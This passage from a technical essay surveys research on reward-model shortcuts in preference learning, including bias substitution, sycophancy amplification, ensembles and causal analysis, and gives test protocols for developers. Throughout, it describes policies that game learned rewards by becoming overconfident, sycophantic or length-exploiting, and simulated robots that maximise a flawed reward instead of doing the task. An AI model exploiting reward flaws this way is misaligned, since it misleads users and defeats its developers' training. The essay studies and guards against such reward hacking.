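Crome also depends on the language model that names the causal attributes. If that model lists thoroughness, the upgrades will in effect reward length, and no later step checks the list. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment using a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, to choose the attributes and write the edits. Crome still beat RRM, which they take as evidence that the method does more than pass on the stronger model's knowledge. But its lead shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench, so the choice of model accounts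 for at least half of the advantage.

Training on ties can also teach a reward model to ignore length that carries information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues divide the influences on a language-model judge into desirability, which includes correctness and does not depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. They found that length affected verdicts through the amount of information in the response. If a tie pairs a full explanation with its summary, the reward model learns to give no credit for the information the summary leaves out.

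Fein and colleagues set a narrower target for their mathematics test. They allow reward to vary with length in general, but not among equally correct answers. This target suits problems with one right answer. For advice or explanations, equal correctness is not enough to justify equal reward, because two correct answers can differ greatly in helpfulness.

Finally, edited data cover only the edits someone made, a limitation known from earlier work on text classification. In 2019, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton proposed training classifiers on pairs of texts that differ as little as possible but have different labels. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, Joshi and He found in 2022 that such data can be ineffective because the edits lack variety. For example, if editors reverse the sentiment of most film reviews by replacing "great" with "terrible", a classifier learns a lot about those two words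 but little about irony.

Bharadwaj and colleagues respond by aiming each edit at a known bias. This makes variety less important for the chosen attribute but does not help with others. Crome's results are better evidence of wider coverage, because it beat the baselines on 21 of the 23 kinds of altered text in reWordBench without training on any of them. Those alterations do not include adding a user's mistaken opinion, so the result is weak evidence of how Crome affects the scoring of responses that agree with one.

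### Checks before training

Most of these faults can be found by inspecting the pairs, which takes less work than training a reward model and auditing it.

1. Start from the audit, and edit only attributes that the reward model favours more or less than people do. This would have spared Bharadwaj and colleagues' models the correction for lists.
2. Show people about 100 pairs of each kind without the intended labels. They should choose either side of a tie about equally often, and should prefer the upgraded version of an answer. If they choose the longer side of the ties 65 times, the edits probably added something useful, or the annotators like length. Their written reasons can help to tell which.
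3. Compare winners and losers on attributes the edit should have left alone, such as length, formatting and the number of factual claims. If winners are longer in far more than half of the upgrade pairs, add pairs in which the better answer is shorter.
4. Train a small classifier to pick the winner without seeing the prompt. Some success is natural when the edits introduce factual errors, but high accuracy on other pairs suggests that the rewriter left a recognisable trace. Passing both sides through the rewriter reduces that trace.
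5. Plant some failed edits, such as a "padded" answer that contains a new fact, and count how many the automatic filter catches. Its overall rejection rate cannot show whether it works.
6. For borrowed responses, remove near-duplicate prompts and generic refusals, and read a sample of cases in which a previously rejected answer now wins.
7. Set aside pairs made by a different rewriter, and pairs for at least one attribute that the training edits do not touch. The former test whether the model learned the attribute or one rewriter's habits, and the latter whether the correction reaches beyond the edits.

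## Checking the corrected reward under optimisation

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and responses. Optimisation, whether by training a policy or by picking the best of $N$ responses, then favours high-scoring responses that may be rare in the audit set. The responses a policy produces after optimisation make up its policy-induced distribution. Lamparth and colleagues study a failure they call bias substitution, which appears only in this second distribution. The developer removes one shortcut from the reward, and the optimised policy exploits another.

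### A correction that passes its own audit

Many published corrections estimate how much the score depends on an attribute and subtract that amount. To describe them in general terms, Lamparth and colleagues take a list of attributes $\Phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K)$, such as length and stated confidence, and find the weighted sum of them that comes closest to the scores in the audit set. The weights are

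$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r]$$

Each weight $g_i$ is a regression coefficient, which they call the reward model's linear reliance on attribute $i$. The correction subtracts that attribute's contribution:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

If the developer repeats the regression on the same audit set, the coefficient for the corrected attribute will be exactly zero and the others will be unchanged. This follows from algebra for any reward model, so it can't be used to predict how a policy trained on the new reward will behave.

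### A case with two attributes

Suppose a reference policy's responses vary in length and confidence, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Longer responses hedge more, and the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5. The reward model gives one point per standard deviation of length and half a point per standard deviation of confidence.

If the attributes follow a normal distribution with covariance $S$ and the reward is $w^{\top}\phi$, the optimised policy has a simple form. Multiplying the reference density by $e^{w^{\top}\phi/\beta}$ and completing the square gives

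$$e^{-\frac12 \phi^{\top}S^{-1}\phi}\; e^{w^{\top}\phi/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-\frac12 (\phi - Sw/\beta)^{\top}S^{-1}(\phi - Sw/\beta)}$$

The covariance stays the same and the average moves by $Sw/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the shifts in length and confidence before and after the correction are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.75\\ 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.25\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

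Under the original reward, the length bonus favoured long, hedged responses and exactly cancelled the effect of the confidence bonus. Once the length bonus is removed, confidence rises by half a standard deviation, although the weight on confidence is unchanged. Responses also become shorter than they were before training, because confident responses tend to be short.

Removing only part of the length weight reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Removing a fraction $c$ shifts average length by $0.75 - c$ and average confidence by $0.5c$. At $c = 0.75$, average length does not change, but average confidence still rises by 0.375. Only a reward with no weight on either attribute leaves both averages unchanged.

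The correction also shrinks the spread of the scores, from a standard deviation of 0.87 to 0.5. Many training systems rescale rewards to a standard spread. If the developer restores the original spread, the shifts grow to −0.43 and 0.87. Rescaling doesn't change ranking accuracy, so the developer can't use that accuracy to detect the larger shifts.

### What an audit can and cannot distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy optimised against the corrected reward with the one optimised against the original. They check whether the true reward (the actual quality of the responses) differs between the two policies, and whether any unwanted attribute other than the corrected one does.

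| True reward | Other unwanted attributes unchanged | Another unwanted attribute changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The outcome can also depend on the audit set used to estimate the correction, for example on whether people or a language model labelled it.

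They then prove that no score computed from the audit distribution alone can reliably tell apart success, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every audit response. The proof keeps the audit set, the reward model and the correction fixed and varies only the reference policy.

To continue the example with a version of their construction, let the reward be the sum of length, confidence and quality, where quality is the true reward. The three attributes are uncorrelated in the audit set, but length correlates with the other two in the reference policies. With $\beta = 1$, removing length from the reward then changes the average of each of the other two by minus its correlation with length.

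| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Each audit score is the same in all four rows. Lamparth and colleagues' proof uses a positive correlation between length and the other unwanted attribute, so removing the length weight makes that attribute less common. Their definition still counts this decrease as substitution because it counts any change. A developer should therefore record the direction of any change.

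The companion theorem states that the developer can separate the outcomes by also using the two policy-induced distributions, if someone has listed the unwanted attributes. Its proof is short because the classes are defined by changes in those distributions. Applying the theorem is hard because the developer needs a trustworthy measure of true reward and a list that includes whatever the policy will exploit.

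Audits still have some use despite the impossibility result. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models trained on increasingly noisy labels. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the resulting policy under best-of-$N$ selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. These correlations are strong enough to help in choosing between reward models, but too weak to certify a particular correction.

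The theorem also requires that the audit responses not come from the reference policy. If they do come from that policy and $\beta$ is known, the developer can estimate the changes without training anything by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

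To test for bias substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the reward model Skywork-V2-8B. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and trained four policies at each setting.

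| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned after a user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

TriviaQA consists of open-ended factual questions, and the stated confidence is the probability the policy gave for its own answers to them. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the deterioration.

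The policy became overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell. The gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and four from higher confidence. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The evidence that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence is indirect. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward model favoured confident responses from these policies. They relied on earlier findings, including one by Leng and colleagues that reward models give the same response a higher score when it comes with a higher confidence figure. Lamparth and colleagues also chose the size of the length penalty themselves instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length. Their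 experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm that common checks miss, but a correction that removed only the reward model's own length bonus might do less harm.

They also cite a study by Miao and colleagues in which a policy trained with a length penalty became overly cautious and refused too often. This side effect differs from overconfidence, so a developer can't rely on checking the attribute that changed in someone else's experiment.

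### Two published corrections under best-of-64 selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two length corrections on five reward models. Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts a fitted curve of score against length, and Fein and colleagues' method removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's activations. Each reward model chose among 64 responses to every prompt.

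On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled all responses. But best-of-$N$ selection compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The win rates below are statistically adjusted for length and compare the selected responses with those selected using the uncorrected reward model.

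| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | Calibrated | Direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
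| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Confounding by the prompt is a likely reason for the difference between the methods. A prompt affects both the length of its responses and their scores, so a curve fitted across prompts mixes the prompt's effects with the effect of length on the reward model's score. Fein and colleagues' method removes this confounding because it estimates its direction from long and short responses to the same prompt.

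The results on GSM8K fit the same explanation. After calibration, longer solutions to the same problem scored higher with all five reward models, though two had slightly favoured shorter ones before. If hard problems lead to long solutions and low scores, a pooled curve falls with length, and subtracting it gives long solutions an undeserved bonus. With RM-RB2, the accuracy of the chosen solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

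Most of the changes in win rate are small, and the length-adjusted win rate still varies with length. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure other unwanted attributes in this test, so the losses could come from substitution or overcorrection. Most important for a developer, the correction nearly eliminated the pooled correlation even though it made selection worse in some cases.

### How often the conditions for substitution arise

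Bias substitution requires unwanted attributes to be correlated in the reference policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues looked for a correlation between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight language models. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, limited to those where other users said they had.

Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. The researchers found no reliable relation between length and each model's yes-or-no verdict, but that verdict came from a separate query, so it did not describe the response whose length they measured.

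Penalising length on such prompts could therefore favour endorsement. The evidence is observational, and endorsing responses were shorter on average in only six of the eight models, so the penalty might affect another policy differently. In the GRPO experiment, the penalty did not significantly change how often the policy gave in to a user's objection.

Lamparth and colleagues then examined 30 published works on correcting reward biases. None reported enough to show that its correction succeeded by the team's definition. In five, there was evidence that true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two that evidence came from the re-test above. Another twelve reported a better policy but did not measure the full set of other unwanted attributes, and the remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's true reward. None measured the optimised policy's confidence.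 Many of these methods may still work despite the gaps in the evidence.

### Regression coefficients and direct effects

Lamparth and colleagues describe these corrections as associational. Each subtracts a regression coefficient, whereas a causal correction would target the attribute's direct effect on true reward, holding the other attributes fixed. Estimating that effect requires interventions or strong independence assumptions that preference data alone cannot support.

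The coefficient also depends on which attributes are in the regression. For the faultless reward model in the two-generator example, the coefficient for length is 0.24 if length is the only attribute and zero if quality is included.

A better causal estimate would avoid subtracting that spurious 0.24, but it would not prevent bias substitution. In the two-attribute case, the length weight of one point is exactly the direct effect of length on the score. Removing it still makes the policy's responses more confident, because the result depends on the remaining weights and on how the attributes are correlated in those responses. A developer therefore needs to test the policy even after estimating the shortcut's effect perfectly.

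Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the classification has limits. It tracks only averages, so it would miss a policy that became bolder on half its prompts and more hesitant on the rest. It also treats each attribute as either wanted or unwanted. Length is partly useful, as a mediator of detail, so the classification may count it as wanted and fail to detect any shift towards it. Their reinforcement learning experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

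### How training amplifies sycophancy

Optimising against an uncorrected reward can also make a policy more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues trace this effect from annotators' choices to the policy's behaviour. Under weak optimisation, their amplification rule reduces to a comparison of average scores. The policy agrees with a false claim more often if agreeing responses score higher on average than responses that correct it.

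They link that gap to the labels through pairs containing one agreeing response $y_1$ and one correction $y_0$:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\big[\sigma^{-1}\big(P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators' preferences exactly, the learned reward favours agreement on average precisely when $B(x)$ is positive. Counting how many pairs each side wins can give the wrong answer. Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but in the tenth the correction is so clear that they prefer it 99% of the time. Agreement wins 90% of the pairs, but $B(x)$ is about −0.28, so the reward favours correction on average.

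Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, but they have not tested this. In that situation, as described earlier, the user's belief confounds agreement and approval.

They tested whether the gap in average scores predicts behaviour. They divided prompts according to whether a reward model scored agreeing with the user's mistake or correcting it higher, using responses from a different language model, then applied best-of-$N$ selection. As $N$ increased, agreement became more common on the prompts where it scored higher and less common on the others. A well-chosen audit can therefore predict the direction of a change in behaviour, even for responses from another model.

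Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from every response that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its level in the reference policy is

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}]}\right\}$$

with both averages taken over the reference policy's responses. Among all policies that meet this condition, the penalised one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce.

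The right penalty depends on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% score 3. If 30% of the reference policy's responses agree, training with $\beta = 2$ lowers agreement to 26%, so no penalty is needed. With $\beta = 0.5$, agreement rises to 71%, and the formula gives a penalty of 0.86 points. A penalty tuned under weak optimisation can therefore fail under stronger optimisation.

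This correction can also shift other attributes, such as length. It lowers the score of all agreeing responses to a prompt equally, so it changes the proportion of responses that agree without changing which agreeing responses are more likely. If agreeing responses are on average 125 characters shorter than the others, reducing agreement from 76% to 30% lengthens the average response by about 57 characters.

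Shapira and colleagues do not test the correction. The correction requires a detector of agreement that stays reliable while the policy trains against it, and a policy could learn to endorse a claim through framing that the detector misses. Using a separate penalty for each prompt is also resource-intensive, so they suggest a single penalty for all prompts with a false claim. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection.

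### A test protocol

The steps below extend Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations into a test that a developer can run before adopting a corrected reward model.

1. **Fix the measurements in advance.** List the unwanted attributes, including at least length, stated confidence and agreement with users' mistakes. Choose a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward model, such as open questions with known answers and blind human ratings. MMLU alone would have missed the harm in the GRPO experiment.
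2. **Decide how large a change matters.** For example, allow a change of up to two points in stated confidence. Lamparth and colleagues by default treat a change within sampling error as no change, which makes it easier for a small, noisy study to find no substitution. Require the whole confidence interval to fall within the allowed range instead.
3. **Check the scores within prompts.** Generate 64 responses to each of several hundred new prompts, using the policy that will be trained. Compare the correlation between reward and each attribute within prompts, and the standard deviation of the scores, before and after the correction.
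4. **Run best-of-$N$ selection.** Let the original and corrected reward models choose from the same responses, with $N$ set to 4, 16 and 64. Measure quality and every listed attribute in the chosen responses. This is cheap, and a change that grows with $N$ is a warning about stronger optimisation.
5. **Train policies.** Run short reinforcement learning with each reward, from at least two reference policies of different origins, and use the intended $\beta$ and reward scaling. Train at least four policies per setting. If the results vary widely between runs, add runs before adding test questions.
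6. **Classify the result.** Compare the policies trained with the original and corrected rewards, and report the size and direction of every change. If quality falls, repeat the test with a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction. An improvement over the original reward at one of these strengths means that the full correction was too large. If none helps, the correction may have removed something useful.
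7. **Repeat with a different audit set.** Estimate the correction once from human labels and once from a language model's labels. If the two versions lead to different outcomes, the correction depends too much on who labelled the data.
8. **Investigate any attribute that moved.** Apply the double-rewrite audit to the new policy's responses. If the reward model favours the attribute more than people do, correct both shortcuts together and return to step 3. If it doesn't, look for another attribute that the policy is exploiting and that goes together with the one that moved.

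## What a causal analysis predicts that a robustness analysis does not

Much of the advice so far makes sense without a causal graph. On the robustness view, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but stops predicting them when the data change, and the source of the correlation matters little. The remedies are to collect varied data, combine several reward models and train harder on the cases that go wrong. The causal view requires more assumptions, so it should yield predictions that the robustness view does not. Five candidate predictions are worth testing.

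### The robustness remedies

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a reward model can do badly on a small group of pairs if it does well on the rest. Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_r \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim g}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the better response is also the longer one in 90% of pairs. A reward model that scores responses mostly by length will have a low average loss but a high loss on the other 10%. Worst-group training keeps adding weight to those pairs until relying on length no longer lowers the weighted loss. This method needs a group label for every pair and enough pairs in each group.

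An ensemble trains several reward models and combines their scores. Write the score from model $m$ as

$$r_m(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + d(x,y) + e_m(x,y)$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $d$ is an error that all the models share and $e_m$ is an error peculiar to one of them. If the individual errors are independent with variance $v$, averaging $M$ models reduces that variance to $v/M$. The shared error $d$ stays the same size. Some developers also subtract the standard deviation between the models, to penalise responses on which they disagree, but this does nothing about $d$ because the models agree on it. Weight averaging combines the parameters of several trained models into one network, which is cheaper to run.

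### What ensembles fixed and what they left

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured both kinds of error. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. The preference data therefore left the models' scores on new responses largely undetermined.

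Ensembles helped with this. When a single reward model picked the best of several summaries, its choice beat an ordinary output of the policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining reached 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately reached 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, which may inflate all three figures, but a separate language model also rated the ensembles higher.

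Reinforcement learning exposed the errors that the reward models shared. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were in list form, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Confounding does not easily explain the lists, because list form and preference labels had no overall correlation in the data. The reward models seem to have extrapolated in the same wrong direction, as a robustness analysis would predict.

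Later work has concentrated on reducing the compute that ensembles need and making their members more diverse. *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges several expert networks into one reward model, describes ensembles whose members share a backbone and differ only in their output layers or in small sets of added weights. Members that need less compute also tend to be more alike. Tests by Fein and colleagues in 2026 suggest that even a varied ensemble would miss some errors. Averaging their five reward models would cancel part of the error on length, which differed in direction, but not the preference for confident wrong answers, which all five shared. The impossibility result from Lamparth and colleagues also applies to averaged rewards, because it covers any reward that is a single number.

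### An early test with a known true reward

The best controlled evidence comes from simulated robots. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used tasks whose true reward they knew. They recorded a skilled policy while making it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, then paired the recordings and labelled the one with the higher true reward as better. They trained a reward model on 52,326 such pairs and a new policy on that reward model. The table compares this policy with one trained directly on the true reward.

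| Task | Reward model's held-out accuracy | Learned reward: new policy / comparison | True reward: new policy / comparison | Success: new policy / comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In every task, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head because most recordings approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon further back also brought it closer to the mouth.

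The amount of random action is a common cause of how the robot moves and how well it performs, like the generator in the two-generator example. The feeding error is a failure of overlap. Label bias played no part, because the labels came from the true reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) also treats such failures as causal confusion during reward learning.

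A robustness theorist can describe the same table as high accuracy on familiar data and failure on unfamiliar data, and the table doesn't show which description is better. One of the variations is more informative. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task, the policy's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, but a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. The reward model no longer had access to a cause of the labels and relied on whatever correlated with that cause, as an analysis of omitted variables predicts.

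### More data from the same process

If the same users, generators and annotators supply ten times as many pairs, the reward model gets a better estimate of the same association, with any confounding or label bias still in it. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a proof by Moya, Semendinger, Lin and Thornley that, in log-linear models, preference training learns spurious features even with unlimited data.

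The robot experiments support this only in part. As the number of pairs rose from 780 to 52,326, success rose from 4% to 10% at reaching, from 0% to 1% at scratching, and from 6% to 60% at feeding. In a further task, making a simulated cheetah run, the reward learned from the smallest dataset scored the worse policy above the better one, and the reward learned from the largest dataset reversed that order. The data also grew less than the pair counts suggest. Tien and colleagues formed the pairs from 40 and 324 recordings, so the number of pairs grew 67-fold while the amount of distinct behaviour grew eightfold.

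The causal account can explain these differences, because more data should fix a learning failure but not confounding that the model cannot detect. However, nobody used a causal graph to predict beforehand that feeding would improve and scratching would not, so I would call this an explanation more than a successful prediction.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the series of reward models that includes Skywork-V2-8B, reports a test at a much larger scale. The developers added 12 million uncurated preference pairs to their training data, but this did not improve on the model they started with. Adding curated pairs, whose labels people and language models had checked, kept improving it. Adding pairs that had failed the check, with their labels reversed, also helped.

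Robustness theorists could fairly object that they never predicted gains from more data of the same kind. But the developers drew their public data from more than 40 sources, so variety of source was not enough either. Sources can differ in topic but still share labelling habits. Random label errors would also explain the result, and the experiment does not distinguish them from systematic bias.

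The theorist can make a better reply by pointing to the finished models. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, the best of them reached 93.5%, against 62.8% for the best earlier model in the comparison. Its developers built it without a causal graph, but they did change how the labels were produced, which a causal analysis also recommends when annotators are the problem. High scores on RM-Bench also do not mean that the shortcuts are gone, since Skywork-V2-8B still rewarded triple spacing and made-up details.

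### Choosing a penalty from the graph

The causal view is most useful for choosing between the two independence penalties discussed earlier. The causal graph gives a reason to prefer one over the other, which a general appeal to robustness does not. In the planted-phrase experiment, the results followed the order the graph predicted, but the results on film reviews and demographic discrimination were less clear-cut.

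A developer can choose a penalty without the causal graph by assembling a validation set in which the suspect correlation is reversed, training with each penalty, and keeping whichever does best. I would do this even with a graph. The developer has to know which correlation to reverse, but not how it arose. The graph lets the developer avoid training with penalties that cannot work, and it gives some protection when the validation set is small or reverses the wrong correlation.

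### Label bias under worst-group training

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, with 1.5 points for the better response and 0.5 for the longer one. They choose the better response 88% of the time in pairs where it is longer and 73% of the time in pairs where it is shorter. A reward that gives 1.5 points for quality and 0.5 for length minimizes the loss in both groups of pairs. Worst-group training therefore learns this same reward, including the half-point for length, however it weights the two groups.

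The effect of worst-group training depends on how researchers define the groups. In classification, they often use the label as well as the attribute, which for preference data means separating the pairs that the longer response won from those that the shorter one won. With these groups, worst-group training reduces the bonus for length from 0.5 points to about 0.23 if the better response is the longer one in half of all pairs.

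So the prediction fails, at least in part, for groups of this kind. But the calculation would be the same if the half-point were a real benefit, such as useful detail, and worst-group training would remove that benefit too.

The algebra assumes a reward model flexible enough to fit both groups. Real networks fit imperfectly, and annotators' bias may vary from group to group, so the size of the effect in practice has to be measured. In the robot experiments, Tien and colleagues simulated human error in the preferences and found that accuracy stayed high while the resulting policies became much worse. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. These errors did not favour any attribute, so the result is not direct evidence about label bias, but held-out accuracy was a poor guide to the harm they caused.

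### Optimisation as an intervention

Responses were previously long because a strong model wrote them, but training a policy on a reward for length makes them long because length is rewarded. In the two-generator example, long answers get more approval in the pooled data, but selecting the strong generator's longest answers would not raise approval.

We should expect optimisation to break correlations whose common cause, such as which model wrote the answer, is fixed once the policy is fixed, but not every correlation the reward model relied on. Best-of-$N$ selection picks from responses the policy already gives, so a correlation that holds among those responses survives. For example, if the policy's longer answers to a given question tend to be its more careful ones, selecting for length also selects for care. Reinforcement learning can break these correlations too, once it reaches responses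 that the original policy practically never gave.

The spinning robot is an example of this last kind. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between learned rewards and the true reward, where zero means equivalent. A larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training recordings (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the trained policies' behaviour (0.707 against 0.598). The length penalty that made a language model policy less accurate on open questions fits the same pattern.

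A robustness analysis can also account for all of this, since it treats optimisation as another source of distribution shift. Eisenstein and colleagues describe optimisation this way without using a causal graph. The causal analysis adds a claim about which correlations will fail first. One could test this claim by training one reward model on pairs from mixed generators and another on pairs from a single generator, then optimising the same policy against each. The experiments above do not make this comparison.

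### Targeted data against better architectures

A better architecture cannot learn preferences about combinations of attributes that never occur in the data, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for targeted data collection. In their experiment without overlap, no architecture did much better than guessing. Larger reward networks did not reliably help in the robot experiments either.

Targeting also reduces the amount of data needed. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study which ties a developer should add to the training data. They calculate how much each candidate tie should reduce the model's reliance on spurious features, then add the ties with the largest predicted reductions. Across simple models, neural networks and large language models, this worked about as well as adding ties at random but used fewer of them. The exact calculation requires the spurious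 features and the curvature of the training loss, which is often unavailable or takes a lot of computation to estimate. Moya and colleagues also work out when a rule that takes less computation, based on the size of the gap between the model's current scores for the two responses, is a good substitute.

New data do not always correct the confusion, though. Tien and colleagues tried collecting preferences during training, adding ten new recordings of the latest policy, with correct labels, in each of 50 rounds. Test error was very low, but the policies remained poor. This is evidence against a simple version of the causal prediction, that labelling the policy's own mistakes should expose the confusion. I would have expected more improvement, even though the test was preliminary, the additions were small, and the recordings showed whatever the policy happened to do instead of isolating the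 confused feature.

A robustness theorist could accept nearly all of this, since varied data is the main robustness remedy. The disagreement is about which data to collect. To measure how much the choice matters, a study would need to spend the same budget once on targeted or randomised pairs and once on an architectural fix. These studies compare targeted ties with random ones, or one architecture with another, so they do not test the prediction that data would work better than an architectural fix at equal cost.

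### Patterning, a rival without a graph

Wang, Donoway and Murfet target the training data without asking why length correlates with preference. Their method, patterning, identifies which existing pairs push the reward model towards a shortcut.

1. They train a reward model, based on Gemma 2 9B, on 74,508 preference pairs.
2. They sample many slightly different settings of its weights that still fit the data reasonably well. Across these samples they compare the loss $\ell_j$ on each training pair with the loss $\phi_i$ on each part of RM-Bench: the easy pairs, where style favours the better response, the hard pairs and the pairs matched for style. With $L$ for the average training loss, the result is

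$$\chi_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big)$$

which estimates how the loss on part $i$ would respond to extra weight on pair $j$.

3. They specify the change they want, $d\mu$: a higher loss on the easy pairs and a lower one on the hard pairs. Each training pair then gets the weight

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu\big)_j$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$, the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$, finds the smallest reweighting that should produce the change, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

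4. They retrain on the reweighted data. About 5% of the weights are negative, and for those pairs they swap the winner and the loser.

| Accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench, pairs matched for style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on pairs matched for style did not rise, so the model seems to have stopped relying on style without getting better at judging content. A cruder reweighting by length alone overcorrected and lowered RewardBench 2 performance far more, which suggests that the method accounts for something that a word count would miss. The same weights worked on smaller and larger Gemma models, though much less well on a Llama model. Computing them took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics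 processors.

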